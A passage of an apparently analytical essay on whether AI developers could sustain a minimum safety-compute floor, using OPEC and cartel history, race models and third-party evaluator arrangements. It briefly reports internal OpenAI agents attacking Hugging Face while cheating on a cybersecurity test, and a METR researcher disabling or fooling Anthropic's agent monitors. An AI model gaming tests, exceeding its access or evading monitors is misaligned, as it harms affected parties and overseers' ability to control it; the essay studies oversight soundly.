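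Even on the lower estimate, the UAE was leaving a good deal of oil unsold, and it gave up its OPEC membership to sell more. This is some evidence that quotas restrained at least one member after the period Colgan's data cover. According to Rigzone's *UAE Tells OPEC Its Oil Production Surged Last Month*, the UAE reported that its output rose 80% from May to June. Freedom from quotas explains only part of that rise, because the UAE had also found ways to export around the war zone. Its exit reduced OPEC's share of world crude production from 35% to 31%, based on 2025 output.

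Qatar left OPEC in 2019 and Angola left in 2024. Iraq has warned that it may leave too if its quota doesn't rise, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged as Iran war, capacity rifts* (2026). OPEC+ had hoped to settle such complaints with its first review of members' production capacity, and hired an American consulting firm to assess most members. The firm's preliminary figure for Iraq was 4.9 million barrels a day, but Iraq wanted about 6 million. Kazakhstan also said its figure was too low.

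*OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reported that Iraq held up the assessment at the November 29 meeting and that the group failed to agree on its policy for 2027. Delegates said that existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter. Mint's *OPEC+ fails to agree on 2027 oil output plan* (2026) adds that ministers put off the next decision on targets until June 2027, unless the market allows an earlier one. An independent measurement had made the members' dispute more precise but had not led them to agree on how to share the cuts.

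### Why other cartels ended

Cartels often last longer than the temptation to cheat might suggest. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a wide range of empirical studies, in which the average cartel survived for about five years. Many collapsed quickly, others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades.

Cheating ended some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and difficulty adjusting agreements to changed conditions were bigger problems. Price wars often grew out of bargaining over these adjustments, as in 2020. Cartels organised flexibly enough to renegotiate were more likely to survive.

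*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a later statistical study by the same two economists, found that cartels with a plan for handling swings in demand were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels", they write. The punishment may not have caused the collapses, since members are more likely to retaliate when an agreement is already failing. The study also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long a cartel lasted, while market interest rates did not. A safety floor may therefore be in more danger from one developer running short of money than from a general rise in borrowing costs.

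The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s, when such cartels were still legal. It gave each railway a share of the traffic and collected weekly figures from all of them. Robert Porter's 1983 study of weekly data from 1880 to 1886 found that changes in demand and cost could not explain the movements in price. The railways had switched between cooperation and price wars, and prices were about two thirds higher when they cooperated. The cartel survived several of these wars. In the theory Porter was testing, a war can start even if nobody has cheated, because members can't always tell a rival's secret discount from a fall in demand.

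American sugar refiners punished cheating more mildly. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin (2001) read notes of the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a trade association through which the refiners colluded from the late 1920s until 1936. Its members agreed on common business practices that made price-cutting easier to see, including a ban on secret discounts, but did not fix prices or output. Some refiners cheated anyway, but retaliation was limited and did not turn into an all-out price war. Members used the meetings to work out whether someone had broken a rule, to explain unusual actions before others misread them, and to adapt the rules to cases nobody had foreseen.

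The International Tin Council, whose members were governments of tin-producing and tin-consuming countries, supported the price of tin by limiting exports and buying tin for a shared stockpile. The high price encouraged production in countries outside the agreement, notably Brazil, so the council had to keep buying. It could have run out of money this way even if its members had kept perfectly to their export limits. In October 1985 its funds ran out, and it could not pay its banks and brokers. The London Metal Exchange suspended trading in tin, and the price fell by about half over the following months.

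Known cartels are a biased sample of the agreements that companies have made or tried to make. Levenstein and Suslow's 2011 data, for instance, come from international cartels that American and European authorities prosecuted. The data omit undiscovered cartels, some of which may have been unusually stable. They also omit attempts that failed within weeks, because those left few records. These omissions bias the average duration in opposite directions, so the five-year figure is a poor forecast for a safety floor.

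### What carries over to a safety floor

AI developers, like oil producers, could cheat in secret and misreport what they do. They would also have a reason to argue about the baseline. An oil producer wants a high figure for its capacity because that raises the amount it may sell, but a developer that must devote 20% of its research compute to safety wants a low figure for its total research compute. If it has 100,000 research chips and reclassifies 25,000 of them as serving customers, its obligation falls from 20,000 chips to 15,000 without it breaking any promise.

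OPEC's members also want different things. Saudi Arabia has huge reserves and can wait for a higher price, while Iraq wants to sell more now. A developer with plenty of cash and one that must impress investors within months would differ in a similar way. The UAE's exit is a closer parallel for a cap on capability development than for a floor on safety effort, because the UAE had built capacity that its quota did not let it use. A percentage floor still lets a growing developer expand its capability work, so growth gives it less reason to leave.

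The developer that takes the safety floor most seriously could end up in the position Saudi Arabia was in during the early 1980s. If it keeps increasing its own safety work to make up for rivals that do less, it bears most of the burden and falls further behind. It may eventually conclude, as Saudi Arabia did, that it would do better to stop compensating for the others.

Colgan's finding about easy goals also applies here. If all five developers already spend 20% of their compute on safety, they will all comply with a 20% floor without changing what they do. Compliance is informative only if the floor is higher than the share they would have spent anyway. Even then, a shortage of chips for capability work might temporarily keep the safety share high, much as the war in the Gulf held oil producers below their quotas.

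A minimum level of safety effort is harder to police than an oil quota because violations are harder to see. Outsiders can count tankers, watch pipelines and compare exports with customers' reported purchases, so analysts could estimate Kazakhstan's excess production at about 8% within weeks. Extra oil from a large producer also lowers the market price, which everyone can see daily. When a developer cuts its safety work, no market price moves, and its model may look better to customers.

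Oil producers also have less to gain from cheating than AI developers may have. A country that pumps 8% over its quota sells 8% more oil but has less left to sell later, while a country that complies keeps its oil for another year. A developer that holds back cannot store the lead it gave up, and one that cheats may use its better model to build the next one faster. No oil producer expects a few months of overproduction to win it the market permanently, and Saudi Arabia will still be able to flood the market next year however much Kazakhstan pumps this year.

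## Does a shared risk of catastrophe help the floor hold?

Unlike oil producers, AI developers share the risk of a disaster that could put them all out of business. This shared risk helps a safety floor hold only if a developer's own restraint reduces the danger enough to justify what the developer gives up.

### Speed, safety and danger

Fudenberg and Koh model this trade-off with two companies, each of which can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). They treat safety as a threshold, the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one passes it, the shared disaster can strike at any time.

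The *hazard* is the chance of disaster per unit of time. It depends on how far the leading company is above the threshold, so a company in second place can't lower it by slowing down. A racing company moves at speed 1, and a pacing company moves at speed *g*, which keeps it level with the threshold.

Three more numbers describe the companies' profits:

- α is the rate at which a company's profit grows as its own capability rises.
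- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability rises. It is smaller than α, so two companies that advance together both earn more.
- *r* is the discount rate. A higher *r* means a less patient company.

Suppose the companies start level with each other and with the threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. For each unit of current profit, the two possible futures are worth:

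Both pace forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Each formula is the standard present value of a growing income, 1 divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. Racing raises the growth rate from g(α − β) to α − β. The hazard adds to the discount rate because a disaster would cut off the income.

In reality, the hazard would probably rise as capability ran further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the *effective hazard* as the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising one.

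### Three ranges of danger

The main result, Theorem 1, covers strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety, and divides the possibilities by effective hazard.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has the companies pacing forever from a level start.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every opportunity is not.

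The cutoffs come from weighing the hazard that pacing avoids against the growth it gives up. A company that paces alone gives up a fraction 1 − g of its speed and loses (1 − g)α in growth. If both companies pace, each loses only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. In the middle range, the hazard is great enough to justify pacing together but not alone.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ).

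| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

If r = 3 represents a discount rate of 10% a year, one unit of time is 30 years and the cutoffs are hazards of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year.

Faster profit growth would raise the cutoffs a great deal. Suppose full-speed development adds 100 percentage points a year to a developer's profit growth, a rival's full-speed development takes away 80, and safety again advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of 10% and 50% a year. At a hazard of 9% a year, two such developers would rather race than pace, even if someone could enforce a pacing agreement perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh count only the developers' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers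 also cared about the harm to everyone else.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a company is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. The other numbers are as before, but the hazard rises with distance from the threshold and has an effective value of 0.9. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then races on and, by the same formulas, about 0.370 if the rival paces too. The leader should pace if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will do the same.

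### What makes pacing easier to sustain

Under Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 1, faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps because the companies give up less speed by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.4, and a permanent race is no longer possible at 0.7.

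Patience matters less here than in the repeated game between two developers, where the gain from a breach came first and the punishment later. With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't appear in the cutoffs. Patience matters only when the hazard rises as the race goes on, because patient developers give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages.

A higher hazard does not always lead companies to pause if capability is already well above the safety threshold, because they remain in danger during the pause and also give up growth. With a hazard of 0.7 in the example, two evenly matched companies do better by pausing only if safety will catch up within 0.07 units of time, which is about two years at a discount rate of 10% a year. Otherwise, both earn more by continuing to race. An agreement that developers make too late might therefore fail even though the danger is greater.

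Under Proposition 3, which covers grim triggers, permanent pacing lasts only if it is worth at least as much as racing at every capability level the companies will reach. If racing would be worth more at some later level, a company would break the agreement at that point.

Pacing is harder to sustain when rivals see new capabilities only after a delay, because a breach then brings a one-off gain, as in the quarterly game. The result also assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, which keeps the threat to race credible.

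The most profitable cooperation isn't necessarily safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that some pairs of companies in the middle range can both earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. So an agreement that maximised its members' profits might schedule risky development instead of preventing it.

### More developers, less safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies choose only their speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety, which is much closer to the choice that a safety floor restricts. Speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

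If more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. The shared risk of catastrophe doesn't prevent this, because each company weighs its own chance of winning against only its own share of the loss.

When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects AGI to make it worse off. Suppose AGI would earn the winner 100 if there were no disaster, and a disaster would cost every company 60, whether or not it raced. If five equal companies race with a 50% chance of disaster, each expects to gain 10 from its one-in-five chance of winning and lose 30 from the risk of disaster, a net loss of 20. If one drops out and the chance of disaster stays the same, it still expects to lose 30 but can no longer win. Each company therefore stays in the race, though all five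 would be better off if none of them raced. Dziuda gives much the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. It increases the risk of disaster if the number of companies is above the critical number, but lowers it if the number is below, because companies that expect to benefit from AGI then spend enough of the extra resources on safety. Restricting every developer's access to chips could therefore reduce safety in an industry with only a few developers.

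The article also says that rivals should slow down if one company credibly commits to more safety and less speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker response. Its model follows three AI companies from the automation of AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists. If all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company almost stops capability research, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance falls to 57%. It would fall to 6% if all three had to almost stop. Rivals might even speed up in response to a smaller cut, depending on the size of the prize for winning.

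### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), advocates of racing see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper rejects this view, arguing that advocates may overestimate the prize and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Some critics think the situation is instead a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Each company prefers restraint if its rival is restrained, but prefers to race if its rival races. A floor in a stag hunt needs no punishment for breaches if the companies trust each other enough, because a company that expects the others to comply wants to comply too.

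Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, think either game is possible. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and a country gains from accelerating if being first is worth more than the perceived risk. If the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though both countries may still accelerate.

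Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds that the answer can depend on whether the companies' risks add up. Suppose that going ahead with a dangerous system gains a company 3 but creates a risk that lowers each company's payoff by 2. If the risks from two companies add up, each company gains a net 1 by going ahead, whatever the other does. Both therefore go ahead and end up with −1 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that the first company to go ahead creates a risk that lowers each company's payoff by 5, and the second adds nothing to it. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each company holds back as long as the other does but goes ahead if the other already has, because joining in adds no further risk.

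Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula can produce either game, depending on the hazard. Suppose each company must choose once whether to race or pace forever, and can't react to the other. With the numbers used earlier, the values are as follows.

| Hazard | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.294 | 0.417 | Both prefer a race |
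| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.270 | 0.370 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.238 | 0.313 | Stag hunt |

At a hazard of 0.7, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma if they can't react to each other. If each can see and respond to what the other does, neither can race alone forever, and they face a coordination problem instead. People who disagree about which game developers are playing may therefore be making different assumptions about the danger or about how quickly a breach would be detected.

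The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had a similar structure. In each round, two players earned 2 each if both chose unsafe development and 1 each if both chose safe development. But unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, which meant losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always chose safely could expect 59 each, while two who never did could expect 68 times their chance of avoiding a setback. Mutual safety was therefore better only if the maximum risk of a setback was above about 13%.

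Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, denies that greater danger helps at all. In his model, a company decides when to deploy AGI in a winner-takes-all race that is already under way. If its rival will deploy anyway, the company faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so the severity of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. A more severe catastrophe increases the range of circumstances in which companies expect to lose by deploying, but they still deploy. Tan proposes holding the responsible company liable and having companies agree to share the winner's prize.

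Tan's reasoning is sound for a company that can't affect what its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's model contains the same effect, since a company that is level with a racing rival doesn't reduce the hazard by slowing down. But Tan treats the rival's deployment as fixed, while an agreement is meant to change it. The argument explains why a shared danger won't stop a race that everyone expects to continue, but it doesn't show that developers would break an agreement they expected the others to keep.

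*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a company that stops developing can't start again. The result depends on trust, meaning each company's confidence that its rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the companies may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

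### From speed to safety effort

Fudenberg and Koh hold fixed the speed at which safety advances, *g*, but a safety floor would affect it. If more safety work raises *g*, Proposition 1 implies that the floor makes pacing easier to sustain, so the floor could support a cap on development speed.

A safety floor may achieve much less without a limit on speed. In Gan's model, companies devote 5% of their compute to safety without a floor, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A 10% floor lowers that chance to 67.5%, and a 25% floor lowers it to 53.6%. Under the 25% floor, however, the companies also increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute by taking chips away from customers. If the same floor is combined with a common speed limit, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

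The companies speed up because the floor doesn't reduce the reward for winning. In Gan's baseline, a company accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.083, while the three companies acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. Once a floor makes development safer, each month of delay removes less danger, so a company that was content with its speed now wants to go faster.

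Gan's numbers are illustrative. He takes the 75% from a published scenario and chooses the strength of the competition so that companies devote half their compute to capability research. His companies also lose nothing by neglecting their customers. Real developers need the revenue, so he probably overstates how much they would speed up. The model can't be used to test whether developers would breach the floor, because it fixes their safety effort. If the companies in the model could choose that effort, they would voluntarily move chips from serving customers to safety.

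Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't test this either, because safety advances in it without any effort from developers. In practice developers would have to produce much of that progress themselves, and each could benefit from the others' work while doing less of its own. Suppose safety advances at a rate of 0.5, with two developers each contributing half, and one secretly halves its contribution. The rate falls to 0.375, which raises the lower cutoff in the example from 0.5 to 0.625. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is then no longer an equilibrium. The developer that cut its safety work saves a quarter of the total effort, while both face the added danger.

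This temptation should be strongest for research that makes everyone's models safer, such as a new method for detecting deception, because a developer can use its rivals' discoveries. It should be weaker for work that protects only a developer's own models, such as testing them before release or securing them against theft. A developer that cuts this work makes its own models more dangerous and can't rely on its rivals to make up for it.

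## How quickly must rivals be able to see a breach?

A developer that quietly cuts its safety work keeps its advantage until its rivals find out and respond. The *detection lag* is the time rivals take to learn of a breach. A longer lag can cause an otherwise stable safety floor to fail.

George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel's price agreement lasts only as long as its members can catch secret price cuts, because every member has reason to make them. A seller rarely sees a rival's discount, so when it loses more customers than usual, it must judge whether bad luck could explain the loss. One discount to a large buyer is therefore easier to hide than many discounts to small ones. Stigler thought cheating was easiest to detect in public purchasing, where officials open sealed bids and announce every price.

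Nobody announces how AI developers divide their chips between safety and other work. The best available sign of a breach is a rival's model that turns out better than expected, but this is weak evidence. The rival may have moved chips away from safety work, or it may have bought more chips or found a better training method. The model also comes out months after the rival decided how to divide its chips.

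### The cost of each extra quarter

Slow detection has the same effect as fixing compute budgets for several quarters at a time. If a breach goes unanswered for *k* quarters, the breacher earns the temptation payoff *T* in each of them and the punishment payoff *P* only afterwards:

T(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) + δᵏP / (1 − δ).

Always complying is at least as good if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 2, the discount factor must be at least the *k*th root of 2/3.

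| Quarters before rivals respond | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.904 |
| 8 | 0.951 |

With the discount factor used earlier, 0.873, a developer would comply if the lag were two quarters but not three. The lag must be shorter if a breach is more profitable. If a lone breacher earned 8 a quarter instead of 5, the same developer would comply with a lag of one quarter but not two.

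After rivals discover a breach, they may still need to confirm it, decide what to do and wait for a training run to finish before they can reassign their chips. If discovery takes six months and the response takes another six, the total delay of twelve months is too long to keep the agreement stable at a discount factor of 0.873. An inspector who finds breaches within one month would cut the total to seven months, which is short enough even though the response still takes six.

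### False alarms

The grim trigger assumes that developers can tell compliance from a breach. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), which provided the theory behind Porter's railway study, drops that assumption. The companies in its model choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also moves with demand. If the price falls below an agreed level, they all return to full competition for a fixed time and then cooperate again.

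In equilibrium nobody cheats, and every company can work out that the low price came from weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if the cartel forgave low prices, companies could cheat without being punished. The threat of a price war therefore deters cheating only if companies that kept their promises sometimes have to go through one.

The same logic applies to a safety floor. Suppose that each quarter developers receive either an all-clear or a warning about whether everyone complied. If both comply, a warning comes with probability *a*, and if one breaches, it comes with a higher probability *b*. After a warning, both stop complying for *N* quarters. Compared with permanent mutual breach, the agreement is worth

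v = 1 / (1 − δ + δa(1 − δᴺ)),

and complying pays if the expected cost of the extra warnings covers the one-off gain of 2:

δ(b − a)(1 − δᴺ)v ≥ 2.

When δ is 0.873, *a* is 5% and *b* is 90%, a punishment lasting three quarters is too short to deter cheating, but one lasting four is enough. On average, the developers comply for 20 quarters, receive a false warning and then drop below the floor for four. They spend a sixth of their time below the floor even though neither ever cheats. If *a* rises to 10%, the punishment has to last five quarters and false warnings come twice as often, so they spend a third of their time below the floor. If *a* is 30%, no punishment of this kind would work, however patient the developers were.

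Developers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If each quarter carried a 5% chance of a false warning, and the errors were independent, acting only after two warnings in a row would cut the chance of a mistake in any given pair of quarters to 0.25%. But a breacher would then profit for at least two quarters before anyone responded. Better evidence reduces false alarms without this delay. An inspector who can ask why safety compute fell in March may discover that a data centre lost power. The American sugar refiners similarly used their meetings to explain odd-looking sales before others retaliated.

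### Hidden models

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a company could race for months while its public products suggest restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to their model of two companies that choose between racing and pacing. Each company's internal model stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*, then the company deploys it and everyone can see it. They assume that only deployed models earn profits or create danger.

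Suppose one company secretly starts racing while the other keeps pacing. When the first secretly improved model comes out, the rival notices the breach and starts racing too, but its improvements take another *L* to reach the market. By then the secret racer leads by (1 − g)L, where *g* is the speed at which safety advances. Both companies now move at full speed, so the lead never closes.

With a constant hazard λ, and measured from the date when the racer's first improvements come out, racing in secret is worth

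B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

The first integral covers the period when the rival's products still reflect pacing. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the extra profit from the permanent lead. Proposition 4 compares the value of breaching with the value of pacing together, 1 / (r − g(α − β)). In the middle range of danger, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than *L*\*, the lag at which the two values are equal.

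Take the same numbers as before, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Pacing is worth 0.4. Working out the integrals gives

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − 0.5e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) / ((1.5 + λ)(2 + λ)).

Setting this equal to 0.4 and solving for the lag gives

L\* = −ln[0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ)] / (1.5 + λ).

At a hazard of 0.7, the expression in square brackets is 0.648, its logarithm is −0.434, and L\* is 0.434/2.2, or about 0.20.

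| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

As before, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing at hazards below 0.5, and pacing is sustainable at any lag once the hazard is 1 or more. A mutual race is also an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection can make pacing possible but does not ensure it.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a lag of 0.20 is about six years, which is not a demanding standard. But the longest tolerable lag depends heavily on how fast profits grow. In the faster-growing market described earlier, with a discount rate of 30% a year, it is about three months at a hazard of 12% a year, seven months at 15% and fourteen months at 20%. Developers who agree that the danger is real but put it near the bottom of that range would need to monitor one another almost continuously.

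The assumption that only deployed models are dangerous looks doubtful. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal ones trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If models can cause a disaster before they are deployed, a secret race brings the danger forward but not the profit. That makes the race less attractive to the company that starts it, but it also endangers a rival that doesn't know about it.

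Proposition 4 concerns a cap on speed, but a safety floor is harder to monitor in one respect. Releasing a model reveals roughly how capable it is, so rivals can eventually detect a breach of a cap. It doesn't reveal how much compute the developer used for safety. Without someone inside the company to measure that compute, the delay before rivals detect a breach of the floor could be far longer than the time between building a model and releasing it.

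### Seeing restraint as well as cheating

Detection also matters to a developer that wants to be the first to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models this problem with two companies that develop at full speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Developing carries a risk of disaster for both, but once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

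Fudenberg and Koh give lower and upper limits on how far development goes if each company sees at once when the other stops. It goes at least as far as a company would take it if its rival had never started, but no further than the point where a company would stop if it wrongly believed its rival had just stopped for good. In both cases, a company continues as long as the percentage increase in its profits from advancing exceeds the hazard it adds.

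The limits can be close together. In one example, where progress lowers the companies' production costs, the limits are 0.511 and 0.588 units of development time. If the companies instead compete for shares of a prize, the formulas give limits of about 1.9 and 3.5 for one set of the paper's numbers.

The upper limit holds because each company can see when the other stops. At that limit, a company left developing alone would choose to stop, so either company can end the race by stopping first.

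This reasoning can fail if news of a stop arrives late. Until the rival notices, the company that stopped loses customers and still faces the risk that the rival's development creates. In a stationary example, a company's profit grows at a rate α of 0.5 as it advances and shrinks at a rate β of 0.25 as its rival advances, with a hazard λ of 1 and a discount rate *r* of 0.1. Per unit of current profit, a company gets 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if neither ever stops, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never notices. Stopping first pays only if the average detection lag is shorter than

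(λ − α + β) / (rα) = 0.75 / 0.05 = 15.

With a longer average lag, the worst equilibrium is one in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain, but there are others in which both stop. With a shorter lag, both companies stop in every equilibrium, although each would rather stop second. They may overshoot the upper limit while they wait for each other, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

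The limit of 15 is high because the danger in this example is extreme. If one unit is a year, the companies expect a disaster after an average of one year of racing, so even a very slow response is worth waiting for. At a hazard of 0.55, the limit falls to 6.

Permanent stopping is a poor model of a safety budget, which a developer can raise one quarter and cut the next. Fudenberg and Koh say that the upper limit no longer applies if companies can restart, because threats to resume could sustain either a longer race or an earlier stop. But unseen restraint is still costly, because a developer that raises its safety share from 10% to 20%, hoping that others will follow, bears the cost alone until they notice and believe it. It therefore has its own reason to let inspectors in before anyone suspects a breach. Faster news can still tempt rivals to wait for proof before they act, especially if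 they doubt that the other side is rational.

### What outsiders can see from outside

Checking a 20% compute floor requires knowing how much research compute a developer has and how much of it is used for safety work. Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips they hold from their size and power supply. But outsiders can't tell from those estimates how many of the chips are used for research rather than serving customers, or how much of that research is on safety.

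Staff numbers are not much more useful for detecting a breach quickly. Outsiders can use job advertisements and published papers to guess how many safety researchers a company employs, but the company could move fifty of them to a product team without any public sign for months. Developers also publish test results for the models they release, but they choose which results to report and usually publish them after making most of the spending decisions behind the model.

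Internal deployments became somewhat more visible in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its first Frontier Risk Report that May, covering February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies use them. They also heard privately about incidents the companies had not published.

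A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from a finished model. But METR was studying what the models can do, how they behave and how well companies monitor them, whereas enforcing a safety floor requires measuring how much effort each company puts in.

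A company's cooperation doesn't guarantee a good measurement either. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found such answers hard to calibrate. Inspectors could expect similar problems if they asked staff how many hours they spent on safety. Computer records of which team used which chips would be more reliable, if the inspectors could see them.

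### Evaluators inside the companies

The outside evaluators that developers began admitting in autumn 2026 come closest to that kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware and office space at Anthropic. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the task, the four firms can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

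Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four. They appear in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and in an Apollo announcement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
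| Out of reach | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's access at Anthropic might well be enough to check a compute floor. An inspector doesn't need to know a model's architecture to count the chips that safety teams use, and publishing a single percentage would reveal few trade secrets. But measuring safety effort is not among the tasks that either company has announced, and rivals would need the figure promptly to respond to it.

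Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. Reuters describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. If such an evaluator found a breach, the company that committed it could keep the finding from its rivals.

OpenAI's arrangement has drawn sharper criticism. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance.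 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's rules on conversations would matter a great deal in a dispute over a safety floor. Suppose an employee told Apollo that managers had moved 5,000 chips from safety to a training run. Under the rules Zvi quotes, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. Rivals would then have to decide whether OpenAI was hiding a breach or protecting a trade secret. In Green and Porter's model, this kind of ambiguous signal sets off price wars.

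The companies also choose who inspects them. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A rival would have good reason to doubt an all-clear from a firm that depends on the inspected company for income.

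Breaches can also go unseen between temporary or periodic inspections. Suppose METR repeated its February-to-March assessment every six months and took the same seven weeks to publish. A breach that began on April 1 and continued would become public in mid-November. With the earlier payoffs and a discount factor of 0.873, rivals would then have about six weeks to respond before the breach became worthwhile. A developer that breached in April and restored its safety work at the end of July might escape notice unless the assessors also examined its records for the months between visits.

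## What punishment for a breach would be credible?

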